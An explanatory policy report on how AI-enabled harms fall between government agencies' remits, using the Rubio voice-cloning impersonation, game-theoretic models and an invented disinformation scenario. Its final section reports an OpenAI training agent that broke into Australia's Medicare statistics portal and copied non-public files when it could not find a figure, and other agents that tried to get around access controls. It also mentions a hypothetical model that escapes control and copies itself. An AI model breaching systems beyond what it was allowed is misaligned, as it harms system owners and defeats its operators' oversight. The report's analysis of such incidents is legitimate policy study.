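# Who Is Responsible When AI-Enabled Harms Cross Government Agencies

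## What each agency is responsible for

Governments divide security work among specialised agencies. A cyber agency protects computer systems, defence and intelligence services deal with foreign adversaries, a foreign ministry handles relations with other states, and a media or online-safety regulator enforces rules on what broadcasters and platforms carry. Each agency's remit consists of the matters it is responsible for and its legal powers to deal with them. Legislators set most of these remits before AI systems could imitate a voice or carry out a long task alone. An AI-enabled harm is damage that an AI system causes, or that a person or state causes with an AI system's help. Such a harm may fall within several remits or none.

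In mid-June 2025 someone opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the display name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and began contacting politicians, imitating the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State. Hudson and Natanson, in *AI generated voice of Marco Rubio used in alarming impersonation campaign*, based their account on a State Department cable of 3 July, which listed at least five targets: three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. The impostor left voicemails for at least two people, probably hoping to gain access to information or accounts. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, told the reporters that 15 to 20 seconds of recorded speech is enough to copy a voice with services anyone can use. An official told Lee (2025), for *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio*, that the attempts were unsuccessful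 and "not very sophisticated".

The department told its own staff to report such messages to its Bureau of Diplomatic Security and asked everyone else to report them to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The responsible agency therefore depended on who received the message, even though the sender was presumably the same. The department saw "no direct cyber threat" to itself, only a risk that outsiders might reveal information it had shared with them. It was also not known whether another government was involved. In a letter to Rubio dated 14 July, Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, said he had no information pointing to a foreign state (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2025). The same voicemail could have been ordinary fraud, which is a police matter, or espionage, which concerns the intelligence services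 and, through them, the diplomats.

### The four remits

An agency's powers depend on a trigger, the kind of event the law ties them to. The details vary by country, but the United States and the United Kingdom broadly follow the pattern below.

| Agency | Trigger | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber agency | A compromised or endangered computer system | Issue warnings, share technical information, help victims who ask | Prosecute attackers or force its help on a private victim |
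| Defence and intelligence services | A military threat or a foreign power's hostile activity | Gather foreign intelligence; conduct cyber operations with authorisation | Act as a police force at home |
| Foreign ministry | A foreign state's conduct | Protest, warn allies, seek sanctions | Order a platform to remove content |
| Media or online-safety regulator | Published content, or a platform's breach of its duties | Investigate, fine, withdraw a broadcasting licence | Retaliate against a foreign state or repair a hacked system |

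The American cyber agency is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security. In the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), Congress defined an incident as an occurrence that, without lawful authority, endangers a computer system or the integrity, confidentiality or availability of the information on it. The definition does not depend on motive or nationality. An AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps using software tools and often the internet, could therefore cause an incident that nobody intended.

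A cloned voice fits the definition less well, because it deceives a person and may not interfere with any computer. Congress also defined the related term "cybersecurity threat" to exclude speech that the First Amendment protects and acts that violate only a consumer service's terms of use. The first exclusion keeps CISA away from much political falsehood. The second would cover someone whose only violation was opening an account under a false name.

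Even where CISA has a clear trigger, it can mostly only offer help to private victims. Under the U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, it shares warnings and, "upon request", provides technical help, which may include identifying the attacker. The same section lets the agency issue subpoenas to find the owner of a vulnerable system that it cannot otherwise identify. The system must relate to critical infrastructure, each subpoena may cover no more than 20 devices or systems, and personal devices such as mobile phones, including a governor's own, are exempt.

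Britain gave the equivalent job to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The NCSC (2023) gives priority to incidents on networks of national significance. It is not a regulator, and it promises to seek victims' permission before passing their information to one. In a major incident, the NCSC can identify the attacker and the likely motive using GCHQ's access to information, which a purely civilian body would have to ask for.

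Defence and intelligence services have much stronger capabilities but face much tighter conditions on using them. The U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* directs the Secretary of Defense to prepare cyber operations and, "when appropriately authorized", to conduct them in defence of the United States and its allies. It expressly includes responses to malicious cyber activity by a foreign power against the country or a US person. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, some military cyber teams block adversaries' attacks on the nation, some support commanders in the field, and others defend the Defense Department's own networks. The teams that watch adversaries might take an interest in an imitation of the Secretary of State, but only once someone had reason to suspect an adversary was behind it.

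The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) may seek that reason abroad. At home, the U.S. Code's *Director of the Central Intelligence Agency* gives it "no police, subpoena, or law enforcement powers or internal security functions". It could ask a source in a foreign capital about who sent the Rubio messages, but it could not compel an American phone company to hand over records.

A foreign ministry deals with the conduct of other states and has few powers of compulsion. Its usual instruments are protest, persuasion and joint action with allies. In the Rubio case, according to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*, the State Department wrote to all its diplomatic and consular posts and suggested that staff warn their outside contacts. The ministry can go further when it has a state to blame. According to the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee's *Disinformation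 diplomacy* (2026), Germany's Foreign Ministry reported that Russia was using an online outlet, Red, to spread disinformation (falsehoods spread deliberately) in Germany, and the European Union sanctioned the Turkish company that ran it.

The regulator looks first at the content and the company that carries it. In 2022, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, withdrew the UK licence of the Russian state broadcaster RT. That year it also found that RT had broken due impartiality rules in covering the invasion of Ukraine. Without a licence, RT could not lawfully broadcast in Britain, but the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee observed that people there can still find its material on social media. The United States has no general online-safety regulator, so nobody held this role when the Rubio impersonator appeared on Signal.

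Other authorities have narrower responsibilities. Police investigate crimes, which in the United States include impersonating a federal officer in order to deceive. Electoral authorities run elections and, in many countries, enforce campaign rules, so an AI-generated imitation of a candidate may concern them. Privacy authorities act when an organisation misuses or loses personal data. AI safety or security institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test advanced models and advise governments, but the British institute cannot order a company to withdraw a model.

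A single conversation can fall within several of these remits. In May 2025, the FBI first warned that impostors were using AI-generated voice messages to pose as senior officials, and it dated the campaign to that April. *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (FBI, December 2025) traced the activity back to at least 2023. The impostors open with a subject the target knows well and move almost immediately to an encrypted app. There, some ask about trade and security policy, which looks like espionage. Some ask the target to wire money to an overseas bank, which is fraud. Others ask for an authentication code that lets them copy the target's contact list. If the target supplies it, the account is compromised, which is a matter for a cyber agency.

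### Fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has standard terms for situations like this, which it defines in *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015). Fragmentation means that more than one agency, or more than one part of an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and the service could be improved. Overlap means that agencies or programmes have similar goals, engage in similar activities or serve similar people. Duplication means that two or more agencies or programmes do the same thing, or provide the same service to the same people.

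The response to the Rubio messages was fragmented because both the State Department and the FBI were involved. Their work overlapped in that both collected reports of impersonation, and it would have been duplicative if agents from each had interviewed the same governor about the same voicemail.

GAO adds that its definitions do not indicate whether the results are good or bad, but its definition of fragmentation partly does, because it includes "room to improve." The term is more useful without that condition, as a description of several agencies sharing responsibility for one problem. Whether failures follow then has to be checked case by case.

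GAO's own work on consumer products supports the neutral reading. Eight federal agencies oversaw these products in 2014, and two of them regulate certain infant carriers that parents can also use in cars. One agency has expertise in road safety and the other in household products, and officials told GAO that this kind of arrangement makes oversight more thorough. However, it was unclear whether the Coast Guard or the Consumer Product Safety Commission was responsible for some recreational boating equipment. Coast Guard officials said they seldom needed to work with the commission and did so informally, and GAO warned that unsafe products might go unregulated.

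The boating equipment falls in a gap, meaning that it needs attention but no agency clearly has to deal with it. Gaps tend to occur at a seam, where one agency's remit ends, another's begins, and neither is clearly responsible for what happens. A government can have too many agencies working on one part of a problem and none on another. GAO's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes 13 federal agencies with overlapping efforts against scams, but no national strategy and no collaboration on measuring how common scams are. GAO wanted the FBI to lead work on a strategy and, with two consumer agencies, to produce a single estimate of the number of people affected. These audits cover public services, where delay usually costs money. They show that overlap and gaps can coexist, but they are weaker evidence about emergencies, where the same confusion might matter within hours.

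### Hybrid threats, foreign manipulation and attribution

Some hostile campaigns are designed to cross agency remits. A hybrid threat combines several means, such as cyberattacks, false information and economic pressure, and usually stays short of open war. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee uses the broader term hybrid warfare, which also includes regular forces and irregular armed groups. Such a campaign may not meet any single trigger for action, because each component may look minor to the agency that sees it.

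Foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI) is the component that fits the older remits worst. The term covers coordinated, deceptive activity by foreign states, or by groups that may or may not work for them, to distort public debate in another country. Most of it is legal. In 2023, claims spread that bedbugs were overrunning France, and some falsely suggested that Ukrainian refugees had brought them. The following year, a French minister said Russian-linked accounts had artificially amplified the story. By then, British media, including the BBC, had picked it up. Repeating such a rumour involves no hacking and is usually legal. The hidden foreign coordination makes the episode a security matter, but it is also the hardest part to prove.

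Attribution means establishing who was behind an attack, and sometimes saying so publicly. It can begin outside government. The State Department's cable about the Rubio impersonator also mentioned an April 2025 campaign that targeted think tanks, Eastern European activists and dissidents, and former department officials. KSL reported that industry partners had attributed that campaign to a cyber actor associated with Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. There was no such finding for the Rubio messages.

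Who may act depends partly on what is known about the attacker. A cyber agency can help a victim without knowing who the attacker is, and police can open a case against a person unknown. A foreign ministry can't protest to a state until someone names the one responsible, and the legal case for a military response to a foreign power is just as hard to make. British domestic law raises a similar difficulty, because its offence of foreign interference depends on showing that a post appeared at a foreign power's behest. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee considers that a high bar for both platforms and authorities.

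Attribution also presupposes an attacker. The term "AI incident" is broader and covers any event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm, whether or not anyone intended it. If an AI agent enters a computer system without being told to, investigators may find a company that built it and a customer who gave it a task, but no hostile party.

### Why governments divided the work

The simplest reason to divide responsibility among agencies is that the work requires different kinds of expertise. The people who can analyse malicious software are rarely the people who can judge whether a news programme was impartial, and neither group is trained to negotiate with an ambassador. GAO accepts that involving several agencies may be appropriate when a problem is large or complex.

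Other divisions exist to prevent any one agency from holding too much power. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, it denied the agency police powers and internal security functions. The Rockefeller Commission, which President Gerald Ford appointed to examine the CIA's activities inside the United States, quoted this ban in its 1975 report and wrote in its *Legal Analysis* that all the agency's functions must relate in some way to foreign intelligence. The commission investigated the CIA's interception of private mail and Operation CHAOS, a programme that gathered information on domestic dissent. Both took place while the ban was in force, so the ban alone did not restrain the agency, but it gave investigators a standard to judge the agency by. A separate law, the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, restricts the use of federal troops to enforce the law at home.

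Civil liberties also explain some of the limits on agencies outside the military and intelligence services. CISA was set up to defend networks, but it could end up policing opinion if it could treat protected speech as a cybersecurity threat. Regulators' independence from ministers guards against a related danger. Ofcom revoked RT's licence under broadcasting law, but a minister with the same power could use it against a domestic critic by calling them a foreign mouthpiece.

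The NCSC promises victims confidentiality because a company that has just lost its customers' data may hesitate to ask for help if the NCSC would report it to a regulator that can fine it. The NCSC also tells victims that regulators often look favourably on those who come forward early. However, confidentiality means that a regulator with its own duty to act may hear about the incident late, and only if the victim agrees or reports it separately.

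## How gaps between agencies form and how an attacker can use them

Many gaps between agencies form because rules that make sense separately work badly together, as with the NCSC's promise of confidentiality. The five common causes are events that meet no agency's legal trigger, laws that separate foreign threats from domestic ones, laws that require proof of foreign involvement before anyone may act, secrecy that keeps information from the people who need it, and agencies that wait for each other to act first.

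### Events that meet no trigger

Legislators write triggers for the events they have in mind. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) describes how the US Congress adds new duties to old ones over many years, until the result may be something "no one would vote for again". For example, before Congress reformed financial regulation in 2010, several regulators could supervise the same bank, while some nonbank financial firms escaped regulation altogether. Such arrangements tend to last because agencies and the committees that oversee them rarely give up jurisdiction willingly.

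The cloning of Marco Rubio's voice fell outside a cyber agency's remit if it endangered no computer. Events within an agency's remit can also go unreported. Hybrid CoE, a European centre on hybrid threats, warns in its guide for officials, *Tackling the bureaucratic vulnerability* (2020), that specialists often notice something odd in their own field but don't report it because it looks trivial. It is also hard to know what counts as odd. Hybrid CoE estimates that a government needs two to five years to establish what normal activity looks like.

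### Foreign attackers on domestic servers

In 2020 hackers, probably from Russia's foreign intelligence service, hid malicious code in a software update from the Texas company SolarWinds. The update carried the code into the networks of companies and federal agencies. The hackers ran the operation partly from servers they had leased in the United States. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, watches foreign networks but may monitor domestic ones only if they belong to the military.

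In Zero Day's *Mind the Gap*, Glenn Gerstell, formerly the NSA's chief lawyer, explained that when the NSA follows suspicious traffic from abroad to an American server, its responsibility ends there and the FBI or CISA has to take over. An FBI agent who wants to look inside the server writes a sworn statement, which a supervisor and the bureau's lawyers must approve before it goes to a special court for foreign intelligence cases. Gerstell estimated that this process takes several days. By then the hackers may have moved to another server and erased their tracks.

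The same division mattered before the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission reported in 2004 that foreign intelligence agencies were watching for threats overseas while domestic agencies waited for evidence of terrorist cells already in the country. The hijackers were foreigners who had entered the country, and the commission concluded that "no one was looking for a foreign threat to domestic targets".

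A requirement to prove foreign involvement can make the problem worse. In an emergency, American law lets the FBI begin surveillance without a warrant and apply for one within seven days. Senator Ron Wyden asked why this was not enough. Gerstell replied that the FBI must first have probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and investigators often can't tell who is using a server until they have looked inside it. He knew of no case in which the FBI had used the emergency procedure for this kind of investigation. Britain's foreign interference offence also requires a link to a foreign power. An incident may have no foreign attacker, as when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026.

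Gerstell wanted a narrow exception that would let officials examine one suspicious address for up to 72 hours. An expert on the court told Zero Day that this would deliberately bypass the safeguard. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, asked what would happen if the machine belonged to a presidential campaign. Requiring proof delays the response to foreign hackers, but it also stops the government from searching domestic computers on a hunch.

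### Information that cannot travel

On 11 June 2001 an FBI analyst, whom the 9/11 Commission calls "Jane", showed surveillance photographs to FBI agents in New York who were investigating the bombing of the American warship *Cole*. One picture showed Khalid al Mihdhar, who three months later was one of the 9/11 hijackers. Jane had also found NSA reports that linked him to a suspected terrorist facility in the Middle East. A notice on the reports barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators unless a Justice Department office agreed, so she didn't mention them. The agents knew of the facility from an earlier case and would have become very interested in Mihdhar if they had known about the link.

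Jane was also missing information, because the CIA had not circulated its reports on tracking Mihdhar. Her search therefore did not show that he had a US visa. The agent who could have used the information worked for the same bureau as the analyst who held part of it, so gaps can form within an agency as well as between agencies.

Information can also get lost when no rule forbids sharing it. In January 2001, a source who worked with both the CIA and the FBI identified a senior al-Qaeda figure in another photograph. The FBI agent present didn't speak the source's language, and the CIA officer usually didn't translate for him. The identification went into internal CIA reports that FBI investigators could not read. The commission described the agent and the officer as friends and used the episode to show that such gaps appear even when there is goodwill.

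Hybrid CoE reports more ordinary obstacles from its work with officials. Departments use different words for the same activity, and their computer systems often cannot exchange classified material. Hybrid CoE advises intelligence agencies to produce versions of their reports that more people are allowed to read, but some details would expose a source even after careful editing. Smaller countries sometimes share information better because fewer people need to receive it.

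### Waiting for someone else to act

Agencies may fail to act even when they have the powers and information to do so. In the summer of 2001 Attorney General John Ashcroft heard about the terrorist threat and assumed that the FBI was doing what it needed to do, which he later accepted was dangerous. Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, told the 9/11 Commission that he and his superior, Condoleezza Rice, had not thought it was their job to coordinate domestic agencies. Those agencies had no plan for such a threat, and nobody told them to make one.

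The volunteer's dilemma is a simple model of this kind of waiting. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) describes a group in which one volunteer can provide something that everyone wants, but ends up worse off than those who wait. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses. The paper connects the game to what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of bystanders in an emergency to leave it to one another to act.

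Suppose *n* agencies know about an incident and any one of them could deal with it. An agency that acts bears a burden *c*, in staff time or in the risk of blame for overstepping its remit. Every agency gains *b* if any of them acts, and *b* is larger than *c*. An agency that acts therefore gets *b* − *c* for certain, while one that waits gets *b* if another agency acts and nothing otherwise.

Let *q* be the probability that any one agency waits. If all the agencies behave alike, the situation is stable only when acting and waiting are equally attractive, since otherwise each would switch to the better choice:

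*b* − *c* = *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1))

Solving this gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The probability that all *n* agencies wait is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

Suppose the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit, so *c*/*b* is 0.2. A single agency always acts, because no other agency could act instead. With two agencies, each acts 80% of the time, and there is a 4% chance that neither acts. With seven, each acts only about 24% of the time, and the chance that none acts rises to about 15%. As more agencies are added, that chance approaches 20%.

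Whether any agency acts depends heavily on how serious the incident looks. *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict (2009)*, a study from evolutionary biology, found that somebody is more likely to act when collective failure would do more damage. With seven agencies, nobody acts about 3% of the time if the cost of acting is a twentieth of the benefit. If the incident looks minor and the cost is half the benefit, the figure is about 45%. A campaign of small incidents could therefore meet more hesitation than one large attack.

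These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not predict how often governments fail, since nobody has measured *b* and *c* for real agencies. The model assumes that all the agencies have the same costs and benefits, that each knows about the incident and can resolve it alone, and that they decide simultaneously without talking. Real officials can telephone one another, and Diekmann found that only the version with free communication gives a definite answer about what a rational player should do. In *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Weesie (1994) also studied players who can see what the others do and must decide how long to wait for someone else to step in. That is probably closer to a government duty office at night, where somebody does eventually act and the usual harm from waiting is lost hours.

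The effect of group size is also open to dispute. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) assumes that players dislike not knowing the odds. Under that assumption, small groups may still do worse as they grow, but in larger groups some members always volunteer.

In the model, naming a lead agency reduces the probability of inaction to zero, even if that agency can't give the others orders. Diekmann (1993) noted that the game has *n* other stable outcomes, in each of which one player acts and the rest wait, but that players usually cannot reach them without coordination. Announcing that the cyber agency will lead provides that coordination. The other agencies expect it to act, so they have no reason to act themselves. The cyber agency knows that nobody else will act, so it prefers acting and getting *b* − *c* to getting nothing. However, the lead agency still needs legal powers and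 information, which being named lead does not provide.

### Overlap as insurance

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that additional agencies can be a safeguard. The volunteer's dilemma, by contrast, makes them look like a liability. Landau began with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau observed that airliners are reliable because they contain so much redundancy, or spare ways of doing the same job.

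Landau thought government reformers were wrong to treat all duplication as waste. In a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), he drew on the mathematician John von Neumann's proof that unreliable parts can form a system as reliable as its designer likes, given enough spares. If each agency misses a threat 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, two agencies both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), and seven all miss it about 0.02% of the time. Landau also argued an organisation without duplication could not detect its own errors, because it would have nothing to compare its results with.

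The calculation assumes that each agency works equally hard however many others there are. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, dropped that assumption. In his model, a political leader decides how many agencies to assign to a task, and the agencies choose their own policies or levels of effort. Several agencies can achieve less than one because each may leave the work to the others. Redundancy can still help a leader whose aims differ from the agencies' aims, but it helps less if even one agency largely shares the leader's aims. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, also showed that free-riding can make a system with more backup less reliable.

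Redundancy between agencies protects less when they share blind spots, even if everyone works hard. Several agencies may rely on the same intelligence report, buy the same detection software or assume that a message from a ministry's real account is genuine. When a shared weakness like this makes them all fail, engineers call it a common cause failure. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states that no amount of redundancy can bring the total probability of failure below that of the common cause.

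Suppose 5% of threats are of a kind that no agency would recognise, and each agency misses 30% of threats overall. About 5% of threats would then get past all seven agencies, roughly 230 times as many as if their mistakes were independent.

| Number of agencies | Nobody acts (cost is a fifth of benefit) | All miss the threat (independent mistakes) | All miss the threat (5% shared blind spot) |
|---|---|---|---|
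| 1 | 0% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 4 | 12% | 0.8% | 5.5% |
| 7 | 15% | 0.02% | 5.0% |

The first few agencies provide most of the gain in detection, but the risk that nobody acts keeps growing as more are added. On these figures, it makes sense to have several agencies look for a threat and one agency responsible for acting on it.

After the September 2001 attacks, many experts wanted more security guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire through shared errors, guards who relied on one another, and managers who took greater risks because they felt protected. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force and found support for the first two mechanisms but not the third. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, added other arguments, including the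 risk that guards would stop believing they were valued members of a team. He cited some evidence, partly from interviews with guards, that the effects he described had occurred at certain plants. But he pointed out that more guards could still bring a substantial benefit, and that his and Sagan's arguments showed only that the number of guards needed careful thought.

Whether overlap provides insurance also depends on how the agencies' work fits together. Freeman and Rossi prefer the term "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy", which they think lumps together different arrangements. Two agencies may have essentially the same function, as the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission do in American competition law. Several may do related jobs for different products or territories, as in food safety. Agencies with quite different missions may have to cooperate on one task, as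 land managers and law enforcement do on the US border. Or every agency involved may have to agree before anything can happen, as with some permits for power lines.

Landau's calculation applies to the first arrangement, in which any one agency can do the job. Freeman and Rossi give the example of a Coast Guard inspector who finds an oil rig fault that the offshore energy regulator has overlooked. The calculation does not apply when a case must pass through every agency in turn. If seven agencies each do their part correctly 70% of the time, a response that needs all seven succeeds only about 8% of the time. If any one of them were enough, they would catch 99.98% of threats.

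Agencies with the same function don't necessarily back each other up, either. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argued that when Congress gives two agencies the same power, the most common result is that one leaves it unused. Freeman and Rossi still doubt that merging agencies is a general solution, partly because it is rarely politically possible for Congress, and they have more confidence in coordination. But coordination often depends on the agencies' own initiative. *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*, a study of American policymaking, reports that the average law gives powers to almost three agencies and that most joint policymaking is voluntary.

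### A fake minister on a Friday evening

An invented case shows how the causes combine. A country has a cyber agency, a foreign intelligence service, a police force, a foreign ministry and a media regulator, each with the usual powers, but it has no plan for who leads when an incident involves several of them.

**Friday, 18:00.** An attacker who has broken into the energy ministry's social media account posts a fake, AI-generated video of the minister announcing that fuel rationing will begin at midnight.

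**18:20.** A press officer sees the video and finds that the ministry's password no longer works. She calls the IT help desk, which treats the problem as a forgotten password. More than an hour passes before anyone there watches the video.

**At 19:30**, the ministry calls the cyber agency. The duty officer asks whether the intruder has reached government systems, because the account is on a private company's platform and may be outside the agency's remit. Nobody knows, and the agency does not take the case until 21:00.

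At 20:00, hundreds of accounts posing as local drivers describe queues at petrol stations. A contractor abroad runs the accounts, and an AI system writes their posts. Real drivers go to fill their tanks, so real queues form. Viewers complain to the media regulator, which can investigate a platform over several months but cannot order it to delete a video the same night. The regulator logs the complaints to handle on Monday.

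**23:00.** The cyber agency and the platform restore the account and remove the video. The ministry posts a denial from the same account, and the false drivers reply that the denial is the fake. The cyber agency has traced the break-in to a rented server inside the country, which makes the server a police matter. The police need a court order to examine it and get one at 09:00 on Saturday, ten hours later.

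**Also 23:00.** An analyst in the foreign intelligence service sees the news and remembers an allied government's report that a contractor was preparing false accounts in the country's language. He can't share the report without the ally's permission, which arrives at 08:00. He doesn't know about the server because the cyber agency had no reason to tell the foreign intelligence service about a domestic machine.

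At midnight on Saturday, the foreign ministry's duty officer asks the cyber agency which state is responsible. The agency says it does not make such judgements, so the diplomats wait for someone who does.

At 09:30, the prime minister's office puts everyone on one call. Each agency reports that it has done its job, but each had assumed another was preparing the public explanation. By 11:00, the police and the intelligence service have matched the server to the contractor. At noon, 18 hours after the video appeared, the government explains that the break-in, the video and the false drivers were one operation.

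The video was online for five hours, but the government took another 13 to explain what had happened. Most of that time was spent on two overnight waits, one for the court and one for the ally. They happened at the same time, so removing only one would have saved little. A lead agency could have started the call on Friday night and told the public sooner that the video was fake, but it could not have signed the court order or released the ally's report.

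All of these delays could have occurred before modern AI, and the court and the ally still take as long as they did then. AI mainly changes how much an attacker can do during the delays. A team can copy a minister's voice from a short recording. If the minister records a denial, the team could answer it with a second false clip before officials have agreed on their next statement.

AI lets an attacker work at a larger scale for less money. Running hundreds of believable local characters once required many people who could write the language well, and their mistakes could give investigators clues. An AI system can write for all of the characters and keep their stories consistent. The attacker can then keep going after many failures, and might try the same thing on a dozen ministries in a week. Each failed attempt would look minor to the agency that saw it, and agencies in a volunteer's dilemma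 are most likely to wait for another agency to act when the problem looks minor.

AI also makes it easier to combine methods. Breaking into an account, making a film and writing as a local used to require different specialists. A small group may now manage all three, while the government still divides the response among people who have different skills and security clearances and work under different laws. AI can also help defenders, for example by translating posts or spotting that two reports describe the same accounts, but only if the reports reach a system that is allowed to hold both.

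### Do attackers aim at the seams?

The attackers in the invented case need not have known the agencies' responsibilities. They would have wanted the ministry's real account because people trust it, and a Friday evening because offices are empty. Hybrid CoE makes the stronger claim that real adversaries use hybrid threats to exploit gaps between departments and try to divide those departments. Its guide is based on three years of work with officials but gives no cases to support this claim.

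The best evidence that attackers exploit these gaps deliberately comes from General Paul Nakasone, who led both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. In March 2021 he told a Senate committee that adversaries "understand the laws and the policies that we have within our nation" and therefore work through American internet companies (KPBS, 2021). According to The Record's *NSA director says U.S. has a 'blind spot' for detecting attacks* (2021), he repeatedly said that foreign states knew about this blind spot and were using it. Breaking Defense's *Nakasone warns adversaries hack unseen in US* (2021) reported that Chinese hackers, like the SolarWinds hackers, had leased American servers, in their case for attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email software.

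Nakasone had access to intelligence that outsiders do not. He also led agencies that might have gained powers if senators had accepted his account, although he said his agencies need not be the ones to monitor domestic networks.

The hackers may have had other reasons for using American servers. Zero Day notes that data passing between two American computers looks less suspicious than data going straight to Russia or China. A server in the United States would therefore help an intruder avoid a company's own security staff even if the NSA could monitor the whole country. State hackers and ordinary criminals had also used American servers for years. The legal gap may have helped the SolarWinds hackers, but Wyden pointed out that the government also failed to catch them inside nine federal agencies, where it had full legal authority to monitor its own networks.

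Stronger evidence would be a hacker's internal planning document, or proof that a group accepted extra cost or risk to stay on the boundary between two agencies. Nakasone's testimony makes it likely that some capable states know about and exploit the line between foreign and domestic surveillance. It provides much less evidence about whether anyone studies the line between, say, a media regulator and a cyber agency.

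The answer affects what a government gains by closing a gap. Attackers who merely benefit from the gap lose an advantage, whereas those who look for gaps will try the next one. Alperovitch proposed using the second response by making cloud companies verify their foreign customers, to push hackers onto servers abroad, where the NSA could pursue them without a domestic warrant. However, hackers could still hijack verified customers' servers.

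## An incident that fitted no category: the OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal

Gaps between agencies can also matter when nobody intends an attack. In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was training an unreleased AI agent. The agent had to find how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When it couldn't find the figure, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and copied non-public files. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

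OpenAI's models also got into other Australian sites that month. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that one model retrieved system settings and logs from New South Wales's crime statistics bureau, and that agents downloaded survey totals from Victoria's health department. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal body, agents tried to get around access controls but seem to have downloaded only public material. OpenAI said its models took no records about individual patients or crimes from any of the four agencies.

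The direct harm was therefore small. The incident is useful mainly because the government later released documents that show, almost hour by hour, how the news moved from one agency to the next.

### The crisis framework and a warning in February 2026

The Australian Government Crisis Management Framework sets out in advance who takes charge of a national emergency. It lists hazard categories, or types of emergency, and assigns each a lead minister and a coordinating agency. For example, a pandemic goes to the health minister and health department, while a bushfire goes to the minister for emergency management and the National Emergency Management Agency.

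The framework has a separate category for cyber incidents, which it defines as events affecting the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of systems or data, according to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026). An intruder harms confidentiality by reading private files, integrity by altering a system without permission, and availability by locking out authorised users. The cyber security minister leads the response, the Department of Home Affairs coordinates it, and officials follow the Australian Cyber Response Plan.

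In its National AI Plan, published in December 2025, the government promised to deal with AI incidents inside this framework. Two months later, The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, published a warning that AI incidents "do not cleanly map to any listed hazard". It gave two examples. If an AI system coaches someone through making a biological weapon, nobody has breached a computer. If a model escapes its operator's control and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's own behaviour rather than from a compromised system.

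The article predicted that officials would fall back on the cyber arrangements, be unsure who was leading, call in the wrong people, and follow a plan written for a different kind of incident. It recommended adding AI incidents to the framework as a category and writing a dedicated plan for them, as China has. Officials, AI companies and data centre operators would then know one another before a crisis began.

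The biological weapon is the stronger of the two examples. A model that copies itself onto other people's machines without permission harms the integrity of those machines, so it would also be a cyber incident. The Medicare breach, four months later, was closer to this second example.

### From the breach to the Prime Minister's office

In November 2026, at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Most of the following timeline comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which reconstructed it from those documents. Dates are in Australian time; some accounts use American time and so put the breach on 18 June.

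| Date in 2026 | Days since the breach | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | 0 | The agent enters the Medicare statistics portal |
| 12 August | 54 | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| 10 September | 83 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the federal agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | 84 | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 14 September | 87 | They begin to check whether the weakness is real |
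| 15 September | 88 | They confirm it and tell the government's cyber security centre |
| 19 September | 92 | The Prime Minister's office and other central bodies learn of the breach |
| 24 September | 97 | Australians learn of it from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, who is in New York |

OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because its agents had broken into another system in July: Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. After that breach, the company searched records of billions of training and evaluation runs for similar cases. It had documented the Medicare case by 12 August but didn't contact Australia for another 29 days. OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*).

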